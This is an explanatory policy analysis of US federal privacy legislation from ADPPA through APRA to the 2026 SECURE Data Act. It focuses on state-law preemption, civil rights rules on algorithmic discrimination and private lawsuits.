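ADPPA would have overridden the general privacy laws of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Utah and Virginia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022). It would have left in place state laws on civil rights, employee and student privacy, health information and facial recognition, among others. It would also have preserved Californians' right to sue over data breaches and allowed California's privacy agency to enforce the federal law.

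The Leadership Conference, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and their allies found this compromise acceptable. The Lawyers' Committee endorsed the bill because it banned discriminatory uses of data, guarded against biased algorithms and let people sue, as the coalition had asked since 2019.

On August 25, 2022, 48 organizations, not including Upturn, developed the argument in a letter to Speaker Nancy Pelosi, reproduced in EPIC's *Move H.R. 8152, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022). They argued that ADPPA would raise protections even in California, because no state privacy law had civil rights protections, bias testing for algorithms, limits on advertising aimed at children or a private right of action. They overstated the last point, since Californians could already sue over data breaches. But ADPPA would have allowed lawsuits over much more, including discrimination.

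Opponents replied that Congress could provide these protections without taking away the states' power to add to them. California's attorney general and nine others wanted the federal law to be a "floor" rather than a "ceiling," so that states could respond to new technology. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a similar objection and also opposed a clause that would have ended many of the Federal Communications Commission's privacy rules for phone and cable companies.

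The ACLU made the most detailed case against preemption, although it praised ADPPA's data minimization and civil rights rules and took no position on the committee vote. Colorado and Virginia required companies to get consent before processing sensitive data at all, but ADPPA did not. California voters had passed a privacy initiative that the legislature could strengthen but not weaken, whereas a later Congress could weaken a federal law. ADPPA also gave the FTC little power to write rules, so people would often have had to wait for Congress to address new threats. The ACLU wanted preemption only where companies could not practicably comply with both federal and state law. It noted that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had left room for state laws.

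Supporters of preemption in Congress stressed the value of a single national standard. The committee's report cites an estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that separate state laws could cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. The estimate is based on every state passing its own comprehensive law, and only five had done so at the time.

The exchange was easier to accept for residents of the other 45 states, who had no general state privacy law to lose and would have gained a ban on discrimination and a right to sue over it. They would have given up the chance for their own legislatures to pass something stronger later. Californians had more to lose, because they already had a strong law and an agency whose only job was to enforce and update it. In their August letter, the civil rights groups also warned that failure in Congress could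 "forestall progress on this issue for years to come."

### Why the House never voted

The committee approved ADPPA by 53 votes to 2 on July 20, 2022. Before that vote, it rejected an amendment, by 48 to 8, from Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat who wanted to let states go further than the federal law. The bill then needed a vote of the full House, and the Speaker largely controls what comes to the floor.

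Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, responded in a public statement on September 1. She praised the committee's work and welcomed the right to sue, but said that the bill did not guarantee Californians the same essential protections as their existing laws. She cited concerns from Governor Gavin Newsom and the state's privacy agency, and said that states must be able to address rapid changes in technology. This was again the dispute over whether federal law should be a floor or a ceiling for state protections. She did not accept the coalition's claim that Californians would be better protected under the bill. In December, a group of 23 organizations asked her for a vote, but the outcome did not change.

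The bill also faced a problem in the Senate, where Cantwell now chaired the Commerce Committee. According to a June analysis on the legal news site JD Supra, its prospects there were uncertain without her support. Cantwell said the bill had "major enforcement holes." The ACLU had objected to arbitration, the delay before lawsuits and the lack of minimum damages. These may be examples of such holes, and the House committee had fixed only some of them.

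Cantwell also wanted a stronger duty of loyalty, a rule that would stop companies from using people's data against their interests. Her own bill, COPRA, prohibited any use of data that caused or was likely to cause injury to the person concerned, according to the Congressional Research Service. ADPPA's duty of loyalty chapter instead contained a data minimization rule and a list of specific prohibitions. ADPPA might therefore have allowed a harmful use of data that was not on the list and did not break another rule, while COPRA would have prohibited it. ADPPA's sponsors, including Senator Roger Wicker, the committee's senior Republican, replied that the bill struck a meaningful balance on the issues that had blocked earlier ones.

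The House committee filed its report on December 30, 2022, and the bill was placed on the calendar of measures awaiting a House vote. LegiScan, a legislative tracking service, lists this as the bill's last action. The bill expired when that Congress ended four days later. Its civil rights provisions reappeared in APRA in 2024, but the House sponsors later deleted them.

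## The case for leaving civil rights rules out, and what happened from 2024

Republican leaders and business groups objected mainly to private lawsuits in federal privacy bills, and advertisers to limits on targeted ads, so much of the public opposition had little to do with discrimination. In 2022 the House committee approved ADPPA almost unanimously with the civil rights rules in section 207. But those rules had critics, who gained influence after 2024.

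### Arguments against the civil rights rules

If existing civil rights law already covers algorithms, a privacy law does not need its own ban on discrimination. House Republicans took this approach in the SECURE Data Act, a general privacy bill they introduced in 2026. Its one-sentence civil rights provision forbids companies to process personal data in violation of a federal anti-discrimination law.

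Some evidence supports this view. The ACLU relied on existing employment law in its 2018 complaint over Facebook job ads, and the Justice Department has argued that the Fair Housing Act applies to tenant screening companies. A second ban with different wording could also leave companies unsure which standard to follow.

In *Statement of David Brody*, Brody (2024) gave the Lawyers' Committee's answer at a House hearing. He said an online retailer could charge women higher prices or refuse to sell to Christians without breaking federal civil rights law. He also pointed to the gap in Title VII for companies that help employers find workers, citing *Help Wanted*, a 2018 Upturn report on hiring algorithms by Rieke and Bogen. Upturn's research therefore reached Congress during the debate on APRA. Brody's examples make a good case for new rules on retailers and recruiting software, but a weaker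 one for new rules on landlords and employers, whom the law already covers.

Other critics object to disparate impact liability itself. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case, a city had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in a concurrence that disparate impact rules often push employers to base decisions on racial outcomes. President Trump made a similar argument in an executive order of April 23, 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which told federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers and tenants can still bring such claims themselves.

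Suppose a lender's model approves 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants. The lender may be able to justify the gap in court, but only after paying lawyers and experts. Critics worry that it might find it cheaper to adjust its approvals until the gap disappears, and they would call that adjustment racial discrimination.

Civil rights groups reply that disparate impact law does not require equal results, since a company can justify a disparity. Koepke and Yu's argument that a fairer model need not be less accurate also supports this view. The groups are right about the law, but a cautious company may still do more than it requires. ADPPA would have made that more likely, because it did not specify what counts as a justification.

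Business groups also argue that regulation is hardest on small firms. Ashli Watts, head of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that small businesses were struggling with different state requirements, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Power 107's *SECURE Data Act offers 'clear, enforceable' privacy rules* quotes a Chamber of Commerce letter with the same complaint. Both are arguments for a single national standard, which could include civil rights rules or leave them out.

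ADPPA had already partly addressed this concern. It required yearly impact assessments only from the largest companies and exempted most small businesses from private lawsuits. But its lighter duty to evaluate an algorithm before use also applied to smaller developers. A ten-person company selling lending software might have had to hire outside experts to do the evaluation properly.

### Objections to lawsuits and advertising limits

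Congress could pass either a ban on discrimination or a private right of action without the other. Many businesses would accept new privacy rules more readily if only government agencies could enforce them. Brody repeated the coalition's 2019 argument that marginalized communities cannot rely on the government alone, and added that almost every major civil rights law lets individuals sue. He also said the FTC had been underfunded for decades.

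Privacy for America, a lobbying group for advertisers, opposed the June 2024 draft of APRA because the draft would have prohibited standard forms of targeted advertising, according to Biometric Update's *Opposition to U.S. federal privacy law grows louder*. IAPP's *Stakeholders consider impacts of latest APRA draft text* reports that other groups told congressional leaders the text "would eviscerate the modern advertising industry." These groups objected even though the House sponsors had already deleted the civil rights section from that draft.

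Another argument for leaving civil rights rules out is that a narrower bill might pass more easily. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned during the APRA debate that the status quo would continue unless lawmakers aimed for consensus. Civil rights groups also accepted the need to compromise. Brody told Congress that they could not "make the perfect the enemy of the good." But they objected to the June draft because it removed the part of the bill they valued most.

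### Section 113 and its deletion

APRA began in April 2024 with an agreement between Senator Cantwell, whose objections had damaged ADPPA's chances in the Senate, and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Both lawmakers were from Washington State.

The bill's section 113, "Civil Rights and Algorithms," kept the main ideas of ADPPA's section 207. It barred companies from using data to discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability, according to FindBiometrics' *APRA Changes Provoke Criticism Ahead of Committee Markup*. It also required impact assessments and design evaluations for algorithms, as described in Axios' *What's changed in the American Privacy Rights Act* (2024). Another section let people opt out of having an algorithm make consequential decisions about them.

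In his testimony on April 17, Brody called the bill "an imperfect but needed bargain." It corrected two weaknesses of ADPPA by prohibiting forced arbitration of discrimination claims and shortening the wait before individuals could sue. But he warned that an exception to the discrimination ban might accidentally allow advertisers to segregate their audiences by race. The bill also dropped ADPPA's right to sue over violations of the sensitive data rules.

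Brody said the bill had to be at least as strong as state law to justify any preemption. That standard had become harder to meet since 2022, when the coalition defended ADPPA partly by arguing that no state privacy law had civil rights protections. Maryland's legislature had just passed a privacy law with strong civil rights protections, modeled on the House committee's earlier work.

A House subcommittee approved a draft of APRA in May. On June 20 the committee's leaders released a new version without section 113 or the right to opt out of algorithmic decisions. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that they kept other provisions advocates wanted, including data minimization. It cautions that it was too early to be certain why they made the deletions, but notes that Politico reported serious opposition to the previous draft among House Republican leaders at almost the same time. The most likely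 explanation is that the sponsors hoped to win those leaders over.

The sponsors lost support among advocates of civil rights protections by deleting section 113. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Society Letter to House Energy and Commerce Committee Leadership* (2024), dated June 25, urged the committee to postpone its markup and restore the section. The signatories complained that the sponsors had removed it without consulting them or studying the effect on discrimination in areas like housing, jobs and credit. If the section did not return, they wrote, "the bill should not advance."

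The Lawyers' Committee, which had endorsed ADPPA, called a privacy law that ignored discrimination "a house with no foundation." It also objected to a new loophole for data that stays on a person's device. As phones became able to run more software, companies could process more data on them without following the bill's rules. Because of such gaps, the Lawyers' Committee considered the draft weaker than the state laws it would displace.

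### Why the committee cancelled the markup

The committee cancelled its markup on June 27, shortly before it was due to begin. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *House Energy and Commerce Leadership Heed Calls from Civil Rights Leaders* presents the cancellation as a response to the coalition's objections, and TechTarget's *Data privacy legislation delayed as backlash grows* attributes it to intense criticism from civil liberties groups. The timing fits, since the coalition had asked for a postponement two days earlier.

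Other accounts describe a dispute among Republicans. On the eve of the markup, Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise met with the committee's Republicans without Rodgers, according to a Punchbowl News report cited in IAPP's *American Privacy Rights Act markup canceled, next US House steps uncertain*. Scalise reportedly objected to the bill and said that Rodgers had not let him intervene in the drafting. *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup*, from the law firm Akin Gump, attributes the cancellation to Republican opposition to the private right of action. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, also blamed Republican leaders.

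The Republican dispute was probably the main reason the committee cancelled the markup. Republican leaders opposed the bill before the coalition sent its letter, and they had far more power over its future in the House. If the committee had cancelled mainly to satisfy civil rights groups, it could have restored section 113 and set a new date, but it did neither. The coalition's protest may still have contributed by making the bill harder for Democrats to support.

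This episode is also the best available evidence on whether removing civil rights rules helps a privacy bill pass. APRA's sponsors removed them and lost the support of civil rights groups, but did not win over the Republican leaders, who still objected to private lawsuits. ADPPA, which included both civil rights rules and private lawsuits, had passed the committee easily. APRA might have done better if its sponsors had also removed the right to sue.

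### The Republican bill of 2026

In February 2025 the committee's new Republican chair, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, set up a working group to draft another privacy bill, according to Zweifel-Keegan and Botero's *SECURE Data Act*. The group asked for public comments. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Response to House Energy & Commerce Committee Privacy Working Group Request* mostly repeated text from the June 2024 letter, then stated that the organization's position had not changed.

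John Joyce, the Pennsylvania Republican who led the group, introduced the SECURE Data Act as H.R. 8413 on April 21, 2026. One of his aims was a bill that could "earn consensus among committee Republicans," as Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports. The bill resembles privacy laws that many states already have, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape*. It would let people see, correct and delete their data and opt out of targeted advertising.

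| Subject | APRA, spring 2024 | APRA, June 2024 | SECURE Data Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Bans discriminatory uses of personal data | No ban | Bans data processing that already violates federal anti-discrimination law |
| Algorithms | Impact assessments and design evaluations | Neither | Neither |
| Opt-out from algorithmic decisions | Consequential decisions | None | Fully automated denials of health care, rental housing or jobs |
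| Private right of action | Yes | Yes | No |

The SECURE Data Act would give state attorneys general a new power to sue over data processing that violates federal laws against discrimination. It would not stop an online retailer from charging women more, because no federal law currently forbids that. Before suing, a state would have to give the company 45 days' notice, and it could not sue if the company fixed the problem and promised in writing not to repeat it. The FTC could not enforce the civil rights provision and would have to pass complaints to other agencies.

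The bill's exemptions would weaken the provision further. The bill does not cover most financial institutions, nonprofits, public records or data about job applicants. It would offer almost nothing to the renter with an old eviction filing, because it excludes both the court record and most of the data in a tenant screening report. Its right to opt out of automated decisions applies only when no human is involved, so a landlord could avoid it by having an employee review the algorithm's recommendation. The right also does not apply to loans.

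Preemption may matter even more. The bill would displace any state law that "relates to the provisions of this Act," whereas ADPPA specifically preserved state civil rights laws. Pallone said at the June 3 hearing that the bill would invalidate such laws. He may have overstated the risk, since a court could decide that a general civil rights law has too little to do with data processing. But courts have often read "relates to" broadly in other federal statutes. A retailer that used customers' data to charge women more could argue, for example, that the bill displaced California's ban on sex discrimination by businesses, even though the bill itself would not prohibit the practice.

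Republicans replied that a national standard would help people in states with no privacy law. By then 22 states had one, so the bill would give new rights to people in the other 28, though these would mostly concern access to their data and control over it, not discrimination. Guthrie also argued that the United States was competing with China on innovation rather than with Europe on regulation. Fitzgerald (2026), testifying for EPIC, said that weak federal rules with broad preemption would be worse than no federal law.

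In its *Leadership Conference Letter to Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Subcommittee* (2026), the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights argued that the bill would allow algorithmic discrimination to continue. It also criticized the bill's definition of sensitive data for leaving out traits that companies infer, such as religion or disability. Extending the definition to inferred race would protect privacy, but it could also make bias harder to detect without the allowance for testing that Upturn requested in 2023.

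The bill did not advance after the hearing. At the end of August, LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) still listed it as pending in committee. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP called the chance of Congress passing a comprehensive privacy law by the end of the year "vanishingly small" (Quinlan, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, 2026). There were few legislative days left, and no bipartisan privacy bill had real momentum. The SECURE Data Act will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless lawmakers pass it first.

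### A separate civil rights bill

Democrats had meanwhile put the civil rights rules into a separate bill. On December 2, 2025, they reintroduced the AI Civil Rights Act in the House as H.R. 6356. It would ban discriminatory algorithms in consequential decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and credit. Companies would have to evaluate their algorithms for discrimination before using them and assess their effects afterward.

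A separate bill has advantages similar to those Upturn and its allies saw in separate FTC rules. Its sponsors can write definitions suited to discrimination, and they do not have to trade away state privacy laws to get a ban. But a separate bill gives businesses less reason to cooperate. The AI Civil Rights Act does not offer them the single national privacy standard that ADPPA offered in return for the civil rights rules.

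In August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee marked up several technology bills, some of which would protect the privacy of users under 18. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup*, a statement from eight organizations that did not include Upturn, called the markup a missed opportunity because the bills contained no civil rights protections. The groups cited a Leadership Conference poll in which 75% of respondents supported making companies prove that AI used for decisions about jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. Support was 81% among people who expected AI to help them. The result suggests the general idea is popular, but support might fall if a pollster described the cost of audits or explained the dispute over disparate impact.

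The November 2026 midterm elections could also affect which bill comes next. The House majority party chooses the chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, who largely decides which privacy bill the committee considers. A Democratic chair would more likely start with ADPPA or the spring 2024 draft of APRA than with the SECURE Data Act. But any bill would still need to pass the Senate and get either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. He is unlikely to sign a law that expands disparate impact enforcement, because he has ordered agencies to retreat from it.
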